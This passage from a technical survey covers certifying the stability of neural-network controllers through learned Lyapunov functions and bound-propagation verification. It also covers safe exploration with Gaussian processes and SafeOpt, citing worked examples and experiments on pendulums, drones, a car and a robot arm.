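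The guarantee covers only stability, so all other requirements have to be handled through the cost. In one test, the vehicles were not allowed to overshoot their targets vertically by more than 0.1. Without a term for this in the cost, they exceeded the limit 67 per cent of the time. A penalty based on a barrier function reduced this to 5 per cent. Two later papers address such limits more directly. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds convex limits on states and inputs to the learning problem while preserving stability. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) caps the size of the learned input so it cannot overwhelm the linear feedback that stabilizes the plant. A tighter cap makes the loop more robust but leaves less room to improve its performance.

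## Learning a Lyapunov function and verifying it

A Youla controller needs a base controller that already stabilizes the plant, and the semidefinite tests need a plant that splits into a linear part and a bounded remainder. Either requirement can be hard to meet for a strongly nonlinear plant such as a drone. Another approach trains two networks together, one as the controller and one as its Lyapunov function V. A verifier, a program that proves inequalities about networks, then checks that V decreases along every trajectory starting in some region. The method needs the plant's equations and usually a rough linear controller to start from.

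### Two networks and one condition

V has to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build this into the formula. With the target at the origin,

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, R is a matrix of free parameters, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The first term is never negative. The second is positive away from the origin because εI + RᵀR has only positive eigenvalues, the same device that the direct parameterizations use. A simpler option is the quadratic function xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x.

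The controller is constructed similarly. Its output is π(x) − π(0) + u*, clipped to the input limits, where π is a network and u* is the input that holds the plant at the target. This makes the target an equilibrium for any weights, so only the decrease of V remains to be learned and proved.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several such formulas. One is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that changes the distance between two inputs by a factor between μ and ν. This gives

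½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²,

the pair of bounds that a proof of exponential stability needs. It also restricts the shape of the certified region, because no point on the edge of a level set can be more than ν/μ times as far from the target as another.

### Searching for violations

Training aims for V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. The loss at a state is the amount by which this inequality fails, or zero if it holds. The usual procedure is counterexample-guided training:

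1. Give the controller a sensible start. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train it to imitate a linear controller, then train V alone, and only then train both, because joint training from random weights often fails.
2. Draw random states and move each one by gradient ascent towards a larger violation, keeping it inside the chosen box of states.
3. Add the violating states to the training data and adjust both networks to reduce the loss on them.
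4. Repeat until the search finds no more violations, then run the verifier. If the proof fails, go back to training.

Earlier versions called an exact solver in every round to find violations. Yang and colleagues found that gradient ascent produces good enough violations, so the verifier has to run only after training.

Without another term in the loss, the networks could satisfy the condition by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states the region should contain and add a penalty when V is too high at those states.

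Where to draw the states matters more as the number of state variables grows, because the region of attraction then fills a tiny part of any box. In the cart-pole experiment of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, it fills less than 1 per cent. They train V to resemble a function W from a theorem by Zubov, which is 0 at the target and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. For a plant in continuous time, one such function is

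W(x₀) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt).

For example, the loop ẋ = −x + x³ returns to zero from any starting point between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at both ends of that interval. During training, the method samples states both inside the current estimate of the region and where V is close to 1. It also enlarges the box to include trajectories that converge. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

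A search for violations can prove a candidate wrong, but even a thorough one can't prove it right. Suppose the controller makes the state stand still on an interval 0.001 wide, so that a trajectory entering it never reaches the target. Ten thousand random samples between −7 and 7 would miss that interval about half the time. Gradient ascent helps, but it can stop at a local peak where the condition still holds and miss a violation elsewhere.

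### What the verifier has to prove

The verifier works on boxes, whereas V only has to fall inside the certified region, whose shape depends on V. Older methods required V to fall throughout a box B and then took the largest level set that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues relaxed this, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, present the relaxed condition as the standard one for discrete time. For a chosen level ρ, every state x in B must satisfy

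V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B.

The certified region is S = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ}. A state in S fails the first alternative, so it must satisfy the second. The next state is therefore in B with V below ρ, so it is also in S, which makes S forward-invariant. Applying the second alternative at every step gives V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀), so the state converges to the target.

The condition checks separately that the next state stays in the box, so S can extend to the box's sides. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the two-dimensional loop x⁺ = 0.9x, V = ‖x‖² and a square box from −1 to 1. The whole square is invariant, but the older approach certifies only the circle inscribed in it.

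V no longer has to fall outside S, which was decisive for a drone model with six state variables. When Yang and colleagues required V to fall throughout the box, the search kept finding violations, possibly because the box was so large that it included states from which the controller could not stabilize the drone.

### Bounding a box, then splitting it

The tutorial's verifier, α,β-CROWN, proves such conditions by bound propagation. For a given box of states, it computes the range of inputs each operation can receive and encloses the operation between two linear functions over that range. For a ReLU whose input z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above αz for any α between 0 and 1. If the input cannot change sign, the ReLU is exactly linear. The verifier substitutes these bounds backwards from the output to the state to get one linear function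 that lies below the whole expression. Its minimum over the box is at a corner and is easy to compute. If that minimum is at least zero, the inequality holds at every state in the box.

If the minimum is negative, the inequality may still hold, because the linear bounds are loose. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound, which splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half, where the linear bounds are tighter.

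The loop x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6·tanh(x) from the local sector tests, which converges only from |x| below about 6, shows how it works. Take V = |x|, κ = 0.005, ρ = 5.5 and a box from −7 to 7. For positive x, V falls by the required fraction where

D(x) = 0.6·tanh(x) − 0.105x ≥ 0,

and the negative side mirrors the positive one. For positive x, the graph of tanh lies above any straight line joining two of its points, so that line serves as the lower bound on each box.

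| Box | Lowest V | Lower bound on D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 | −0.135 | Split |
| 0 to 3.5 | 0 | 0 | Proved: V falls |
| 3.5 to 7 | 3.5 | −0.135 | Split |
| 3.5 to 5.25 | 3.5 | 0.049 | Proved: V falls |
| 5.25 to 7 | 5.25 | −0.135 | Split |
| 6.125 to 7 | 6.125 | −0.135 | Proved: V is above 5.5 |
| 5.25 to 6.125 | 5.25 | −0.043 | Split |
| 5.25 to 5.6875 | 5.25 | 0.003 | Proved: V falls |
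| 5.6875 to 6.125 | 5.6875 | −0.043 | Proved: V is above 5.5 |

After four splits, the five remaining boxes cover the whole range, and the proof is complete for every start with |x| < 5.5. Wherever V falls, the next state is closer to zero, so it also stays in the box. The older condition would fail here, because V rises between 6 and 7.

Linear bounds do much better than plain intervals. On the box from 0 to 3.5, interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value of 0.105x, which is 0.37, from the lowest value of 0.6·tanh(x), which is 0. No state produces that result, because the two values occur at opposite ends of the box. On any box from 0 to b, the interval bound is −0.105b, which is negative however small b is, so splitting would never finish. The linear bound accounts for both terms depending on the same x.

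Each box has its own pair of lines enclosing tanh, so the error shrinks as the boxes get smaller. The sector bounds in the semidefinite tests also enclose tanh between two lines, but those lines pass through the origin and must hold over the whole region.

In another verifier, Ledesma Martin and Pauli encode each ReLU exactly, using a binary variable for every neuron whose sign is undecided on the box, and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. They still need linear upper and lower bounds on the plant's equations. Once the first box passes, they check successive rings around it, which enlarges the certified region without retraining. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies deep ReLU networks exactly by enumerating the finitely many pieces of the input space on which the network is linear.

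### The neighbourhood of the target

Near the target, the required decrease approaches zero, so even small errors in the bounds can exceed it. In the example, the proof reaches x = 0 because V = |x| and the bounding line passes through zero. It would fail with V = x². On a box from 0 to a small b, the loop is close to x⁺ = 0.5x, and the lowest line above (0.5x)² is 0.25bx. Any line below x² is either negative at zero or nowhere positive on the box. The bound on the decrease is therefore negative somewhere in the box, however small b is.

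One remedy is to tolerate a small violation, as the tutorial's code for a discrete-time loop does with κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The code proves V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This bound guarantees that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but it does not show that the state converges to the target.

In continuous time, the tutorial excludes a small neighbourhood outright. It chooses two levels, c₁ < c₂, and the verifier proves two statements:

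- wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂ in the box, the rate of change of V is at most −κV
- wherever V is at most c₂ on a side of the box, the state's velocity does not point out of the box.

The second statement replaces the requirement that the next state stay in the box. Together, the two statements make both level sets forward-invariant within the box, and every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there, though it might circle the target forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who also exclude a neighbourhood, note that doing so can give practical stability but not convergence to the exact target.

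Linearization can establish stability in the neighbourhood of the target that the Lyapunov proof excludes. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it for an iron ball held up by a magnet. The solver dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions on the main region, and the eigenvalues of the linearized loop establish stability close to the target. In continuous time, these eigenvalues must have negative real parts, and the largest real part here is −7.5. The two proofs can be combined only if the region where the linearization guarantees convergence contains the excluded neighbourhood.

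Skipping the wrong states during verification can undermine the whole certificate. Yang and colleagues found this error in the code of Wu, Clark and colleagues, who had reported a certified controller for a six-variable drone model in 2023. The code should have skipped only states whose coordinates were all smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. Instead it skipped every state with at least one such coordinate, or 47 per cent of the box in which each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. After the correction, training on the drone model no longer succeeded.

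### From counterexamples to certified training

Yang and colleagues certified controllers for a pendulum, a vehicle following a path and a drone moving in a vertical plane. They also gave the first such proofs for controllers that do not measure the whole state. One controller measures only the pendulum's angle, and the other holds a drone's height using lidar measurements of distances to the ground. A learned observer estimates the missing state variables, and the verifier treats the estimation error as additional state, so the drone problem has eight variables. The observer contains an exact copy of the plant model, and the only uncertainty is in the starting state and the starting estimate.

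The networks are small, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller. For the drones, V is a quadratic function rather than a network, so its level sets are ellipsoids, as in the basic semidefinite tests. The advance on these plants comes more from the dynamics and sensors that the verifier can handle than from a more flexible V.

A controller that passes the search for violations can still be hard to verify, because the search tests individual points while the verifier needs tight bounds over boxes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train directly on the verifier's bounds in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Bound propagation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. The training data are boxes that together cover the region of interest. After each pass, the algorithm splits every box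 it could not verify, choosing the direction that lowers the loss most. At least 94 per cent of the boxes passed by the end of training, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest by splitting them further.

The table gives the volume Shi and colleagues report for each certified region. The last column is the share of the box that their own region fills.

| Plant | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Share of box |
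|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 79% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 39% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 1.35 | 8% |
| Drone, take-off and landing model | 6 | – | 47.0 | 0.9% |
| Drone, whole state measured | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% |
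| Drone, lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

When there are many variables, a large ratio of volumes can correspond to a much smaller difference in length. The region for the lidar drone grew 164-fold in volume, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to stretching it by a factor of 1.9 in every direction. Likewise, 0.1 per cent of the box is the volume of a smaller box with sides about 43 per cent as long. Part of the gain for the six-variable drone may also come from the box, which allowed twice the range of tilt angles.

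These experiments approximate each plant's continuous motion in discrete steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds. The proofs apply to the approximation, not to the original equations. They also cover only the finished controller, so training has to take place in simulation.

### A Lyapunov function that may rise for a step

An engineer may already have a good policy from ordinary reinforcement learning and want a certificate for it. The policy's value function, which estimates the future cost from each state, is a natural candidate for V, but it may rise at some steps even when the loop is stable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of its next M values be lower than its current value:

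(1/M)·(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x₀),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1. If none of the next M values were below V(x₀), the left side could not be below it either. So V falls below its current value within M steps, and the argument can start again from there.

V = x² + y² can certify the stable loop (x, y)⁺ = (2y, 0) from the first section only if V is allowed to rise temporarily. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0) and then to the origin, so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of the next two values is 0.8, which is below the starting value of 1.

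The same example shows that the relaxed condition does not guarantee forward invariance. The level set V < 1.5 is part of the region of attraction, but it is not forward-invariant because it contains (0, 1) and not (2, 0). A designer therefore cannot use it to keep the state away from an obstacle. The condition that Long and colleagues verify does require all of the next M states to stay in the box, so trajectories are guaranteed to stay in the box but not in the level set.

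Any loop that satisfies the relaxed condition also has an ordinary Lyapunov function. When M = 2 and the weights are constant and add up to 2, one such function is V(x₀) + (σ₂/2)·V(x₁), which equals x² + 4.2y² in the example. Long and colleagues give a different conversion formula, but it fails on this loop because its value rises from below 1.8 to 4 at the first step from (0, 1). The relaxation is useful in practice because it can certify stability with a simpler V than the ordinary condition would need.

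For linear plants with a discounted quadratic cost, Long and colleagues turn the condition into LMIs. In their example, the optimal controller stabilizes the plant x⁺ = 2x + u for discount factors above 1/3. An earlier one-step test certifies stability only above 0.81. The two-step test lowers this to 0.62, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. V is a multiple of x² here, so it falls at every step whenever the loop is stable. The loop therefore does not need a V that can rise, and the improvement comes from less conservative LMIs.

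For nonlinear policies, V combines the learned value function with a correction network, and another network outputs the weights σᵢ at each state. Long and colleagues apply this to pendulum and cart-pole policies trained with standard algorithms. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth, which makes a steadily falling V hard to find. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum with M = 15, and at all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole with M = 20.

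These results come from sampled states, so they are not proofs. If the test states were independent random draws, the pendulum result would be consistent with violations in up to about 0.03 per cent of the state space, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests also excluded a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.5 for the cart-pole. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying such policies together with learned weights σᵢ is still difficult with existing tools.

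They do prove the condition for small controllers trained together with V, using fixed weights σᵢ. The certified volumes grow with M:

| Plant | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Drone, six variables | 103 | 109 | 114 |

The choice of training procedure seems to matter more than M. With the same box and torque limit, the one-step pendulum controller of Yang and colleagues has a certified region with a volume of 239, far above all three values here. For the drone, their region is much smaller, at 3.29, while even the one-step version here reaches 103. Comparing such volumes is fair only within one paper.

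### Compared with the semidefinite tests

Bound propagation works for a much wider range of plants than sums of squares, which need polynomials. It needs linear bounds for each elementary operation, and α,β-CROWN has them for sines, division, clipping, tanh and many others. Yin and colleagues' sum-of-squares proof for the pendulum covers angles only up to 0.73 radians, while Shi and colleagues' certified region for the weak motor fills 79 per cent of a box that extends to 12 radians, nearly two full turns, on either side. The torque limits are similar, at 0.7 newton-metres for Yin and colleagues and 0.75 for Shi and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues trained their controller to have a large certified region, whereas Yin and colleagues tested one trained only for reward.

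For simple control loops, branch and bound may add nothing. In the one-variable example, it certified every starting point up to 5.5, but the local sector test had already certified those up to 5.9.

A failed check is more informative than a failed SDP because, as the boxes shrink, the verifier often finds a specific state where V does not fall, which can then be used in training. Such a state refutes the candidate V but does not show that the controller is unstable. The verifier can also run out of time without an answer, and the main obstacle is the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) certifies larger invariant regions than a linear controller on a ring of connected systems, but still describes high-dimensional verification as an open challenge.

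The semidefinite tests keep an advantage when the model is uncertain, because an IQC covers a whole set of plants in one proof, whereas Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume exact equations. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the drone's equations with a ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof about that network applies to the original drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error, as with the learned pendulum model in the projection experiments.

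The tutorial shows how to include such a bound. It adds a disturbance w to the verifier's inputs and requires

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the disturbance and never exceeds v. If v ≤ κρ, then V(x⁺) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ whenever V(x) is at most ρ. As long as the verifier also shows that the next state is in the box, the state never leaves the region. In the one-variable example, κρ is 0.0275, so the controller keeps |x| within 5.5 if model error and exploration noise together shift each step by no more than 0.0275. Each component of w adds a dimension to the boxes, and the verifier takes the limit v as given, just as an SDP takes its IQC as given.

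## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A controller can use data it gathers while running to tighten the error bounds on its model. It starts with a policy that is safe in a small region, fits a statistical model with error bounds to its measurements, and takes only actions that are safe for every plant within those bounds. As the bounds tighten, the region it can certify as safe grows.

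The plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u with |u| ≤ 1 shows how model error limits the region that can be certified. Suppose the model predicts the next state to within ±e. Away from the target, applying the full input toward it is certain to reduce |x| if 1.1|x| − 1 + e < |x|, that is, if |x| < 10(1 − e). An error bound of 0.5 certifies states up to |x| = 5, and a bound of 0.1 certifies states up to 9. The true limit is 10. But the controller cannot safely visit x = 9 while its certified region ends at 5, so it has to learn about states outside the region from measurements inside it.

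### Gaussian processes and confidence intervals

The usual model for this purpose is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as random and its values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. Most kernels are large for nearby inputs and small for distant ones, so a measurement at one input also narrows down the function's values nearby.

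After several noisy measurements, stacked in a vector y, the estimate at x and its variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here s² is the noise variance, K holds the covariances between the measured inputs, and k(x) holds those between x and the measured inputs. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation σ is 1 everywhere before any measurement. A single measurement at x = 0 reduces it to 0.10 at x = 0, 0.48 at x = 0.5 and 0.99 at x = 2.

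A confidence interval has the form μ(x) ± βσ(x). With β = 2 it contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time, if one looks at a single input and the function really is a random draw from the model. Safe exploration needs more, because one fixed function has to stay inside the intervals at every input and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value that achieves this, based on earlier work by Abbasi-Yadkori. For normal noise it is

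β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k, a space of functions built from the kernel. The norm grows as the function gets larger or varies more sharply relative to the kernel. For example, the weighted sum of kernels Σ αᵢk(·, xᵢ) has squared norm Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

In the example, B = 1 and δ = 0.01 give β ≈ 4.7. The interval at x = 0.5 is then ±2.3 around the estimate, even though a function with norm at most 1 cannot exceed 1 in absolute value here. With few measurements, a valid interval can be too wide to be useful.

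### Joining the model to a Lyapunov function

Earlier work had used Gaussian processes to estimate regions of attraction for a fixed policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the policy change as well, and much of the later work on safe exploration starts from their result. They split the plant into a known model and an unknown error, and assume that a Lyapunov function V is given. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then its value at the next state is at most

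U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u),

where μ(x, u) is now the predicted next state.

V has to fall at every state in a level set, but the algorithm checks only a grid of states, chosen so that no state is farther than τ from a grid point. Between grid points, the change in V over one step can differ by at most

L_Δ = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V

per unit of distance, where L_f and L_π limit how fast the outputs of the plant and the policy change with their inputs. The condition at each grid point is therefore

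U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − L_Δτ.

The left side contains the margin for model error, and the last term is the margin for grid spacing. If every grid point with V ≤ c passes the check, the level set lies in the region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. This check is cruder than the branch and bound of the last section because it uses one constant for the whole region.

For the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u without an input limit, take the policy u = −0.6x and V = |x|. Then L_Δ is 2.76, and a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of 0.028. The condition becomes βσ < 0.5|x| − 0.028, so at x = 1 the model's error can be as large as 0.47. Where |x| is below about 0.055, even a perfect model fails the condition. The algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that V decreases on the initial safe set, so the starting controller has to cover the neighbourhood of the target.

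An exploratory action only has to keep the next state inside the level set, so that U(x, u) ≤ c. It need not lower V, because the current policy can bring the state back from anywhere in that set. Suppose c = 1 and the error bound is 0.1. The controller may try zero input at x = 0.8, where the next state will lie between 0.78 and 0.98, but not at x = 0.9, where the next state could be 1.09.

Each round of the practical algorithm has four steps:

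1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty where V might not fall.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes the test.
3. Among the state-action pairs that keep the next state in the level set, choose the one with the widest interval for the next value of V. Drive the plant to that state with the current policy and apply the action.
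4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

If a policy update shrinks the certified region, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

The main theorem concerns an idealized version of this algorithm. It assumes that the sensors measure the whole state with noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, that L_f, L_π, L_V and the norm bound B are known, and that the initial policy stabilizes some neighbourhood of the target. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified level set lies in the true region of attraction in every round, and no exploratory action takes the state out of that region. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has also explored everything that a learner with the same start could certify given the next value of V to within a chosen accuracy ε throughout its safe set.

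The exploration guarantee requires the algorithm to find the best policy exactly and to be able to reach any state in the level set. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that the second requirement amounts to resetting the plant by hand at every step. The practical version of the algorithm has no exploration guarantee.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction, so the policy optimal for that model used too little torque and was stable only in a small region. The learned policy was a network with two layers of 32 ReLU neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, the experiment used β = 2, which gives high confidence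 at each state separately but not across all states at once, so the theorem doesn't cover this run. A single simulated system with two state variables is also limited evidence.

### SafeOpt

An engineer who only wants to tune a few gains can avoid modelling the dynamics. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats a whole trial as one measurement. Each trial runs the controller with fixed parameters and yields a reward and a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. SafeOpt models both as functions of the parameters, using Gaussian processes.

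A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change, extends safety from tested parameters to untested ones. If the margin at a is at least l(a), then every a′ with

l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

is safe. For example, if the safety margin at a tested gain is at least 0.6 and changes by at most 2 per unit of gain, all gains within 0.3 are safe to try. From a tested gain of 1, the algorithm can go to 1.3. If the margin there turns out to be at least 0.5, the safe range extends to 1.55. If the margin really does fall by 2 per unit, it is zero at 1.3 and the search in that direction is over.

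Within the safe set, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain parameters among those that might have the highest reward and those whose test might enlarge the set. *Transductive Active Learning* criticizes including the second group, because it makes SafeOpt expand the safe set in every direction, even where the data already rule out a good controller.

 *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proposes to expand it only towards parameters that could still be optimal.

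Two variants matter for robots. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety constraints at once and proves that the safe set grows after a finite number of tests if it can grow at all. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant and counts a parameter as safe when the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

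### Trials on hardware

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed track, driving at about 55 km/h on the straights. Each lap was one test. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and after a simulated sideways jolt of 1 metre, its turning rate had to stay below 0.2 radians per second.

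Their variant of SafeOpt computes the safe set directly from the measurements. If a measured margin is y and the noise is at most E, the true margin is at least y − E, so all parameters within (y − E)/L of the measured one are safe. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among them. In the first experiment, L for the path error was 4 metres over the full range of the parameter. After a lap with a largest error of 1 metre, settings up to a quarter of the range away were therefore safe to try, ignoring the allowance for noise.

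The first experiment tuned one parameter in 15 iterations and improved the tracking score by 70 per cent. The second started from a setting found in the first, tuned three parameters in 13 iterations and improved the score by another 28 per cent. Neither had a safety violation. The Lipschitz constants came from expert judgement and simulation, and a communication fault sent some wrong measurements to the optimizer. If those errors exceeded the assumed noise bound, the proof does not cover the run.

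In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) used their algorithm, CoLSafe, to tune three stiffness gains on a seven-joint Franka robot arm. The arm had to reach a set point without hitting an obstacle, and the search started from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSafe had no failures and improved the reward faster than SafeOpt.

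CoLSafe replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of measurements within a radius λ. The error bound is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as data accumulate, so it never falls below Lλ. This probably explains why CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing after about 60 trials in the paper's simulations, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger.

Both hardware studies adjusted at most three numbers in a controller that already worked. Wendl and colleagues attempt the harder task of learning a whole policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses a learned model of the dynamics and a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or old data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the fallback took over after that action. If the total is below a budget, the learner acts, and otherwise the fallback does. Ignoring discounting, with a budget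 of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action goes ahead if the estimated remaining cost is 5 but not if it is 7.

The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step. The learner trains in the learned model, where a trajectory ends as soon as the fallback would take over and is credited with the reward the fallback is estimated to earn from that point. This encourages the learner to find safe policies that do better than the fallback.

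SOOPER outperformed other safe exploration methods on simulated benchmarks in both safety and reward, and Wendl and colleagues also used it for safe online learning on hardware. The guarantee limits the expected cost, which is weaker than ruling out violations. The experiments use neural networks to model the dynamics, so whether the error bounds are valid has to be tested empirically.

Other recent work changes how the algorithm represents uncertainty or chooses where to explore. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible plants from the Gaussian process and enforces the constraints on all of them. With enough draws, at least one is likely to be close to the true plant everywhere. In practice, far fewer draws than the proof requires gave safe policies. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to states that the plant can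 reach and return from. It measures near the edge of the known safe set, where new data are most likely to enlarge the set, and proves that exploration finishes in finite time.

### Wrong error bounds

Most implementations of SafeOpt use a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical value is too cautious or requires an unknown norm. Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects safety by running each method 10,000 times on each of 100 generated functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. The theoretical versions allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent.

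| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (exact) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise bound only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

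With a norm bound of 2.5, the average violation rate is below 1 per cent, but the guarantee should hold for each function separately, and it fails badly on the worst one. If the bound is set large as a precaution, most runs never get started. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical norm bound from realistic engineering knowledge.

Their alternative, in the last row, is the single-constraint method that Menn and colleagues extended for the car. Its guarantee is deterministic, and β becomes an ordinary tuning parameter that cannot affect safety. But the experiment used a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, with 10 per cent added, and an engineer with a real machine does not know that function.

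If the constant is too small, the guarantee fails. In the SafeOpt example, if the margin can change by 4 per unit of gain instead of 2, the gain of 1.3 that looked safe could have a margin of −0.6. Estimating the constant during the search is circular, because the tests needed for the estimate must already be safe. Menn and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis or simulation data, which at least let an expert judge whether the value is plausible. If the plant behaves discontinuously, there may be no finite constant, and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a slight change of policy can then change the behaviour drastically.

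A deterministic guarantee needs a hard bound on the noise, which Gaussian noise does not have. Even with a correct bound, a safe parameter close to the safety threshold can produce a measurement below it and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise bound to avoid these false alarms, although this makes the safe set smaller.

### Safe regions that are not connected

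Suppose a robot arm passes under an obstacle at gains up to 1.5, hits it between 1.5 and 1.8, and passes over it above 1.8. A search that starts at a gain of 1 never reaches the upper range, even if the best controller is there. A narrow range of gains that is safe by only a small margin can also block the search if the measurements are too imprecise to prove it safe.

Exploring outward from a safe region may never reach the best safe parameter, so the theory sets a weaker goal. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the target as the best parameter in the largest safe set reachable from the starting point, which may be far worse than the best safe parameter overall. Baumann and colleagues mention extensions of SafeOpt that search several separate safe regions. One such approach monitors the state during a trial and switches to a backup controller before the trial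 becomes dangerous, so it can test parameters not known to be safe in advance.

### Learning without a safe start

Every method so far needs at least one safe controller to start from. Baumann and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because without prior knowledge nobody can be confident that the first experiment is safe. The starting controller may perform very badly, though. If an arm has to avoid an obstacle, a controller that barely moves it is a safe start. An unstable plant needs a more capable starting controller, because it falls if the controller does nothing.

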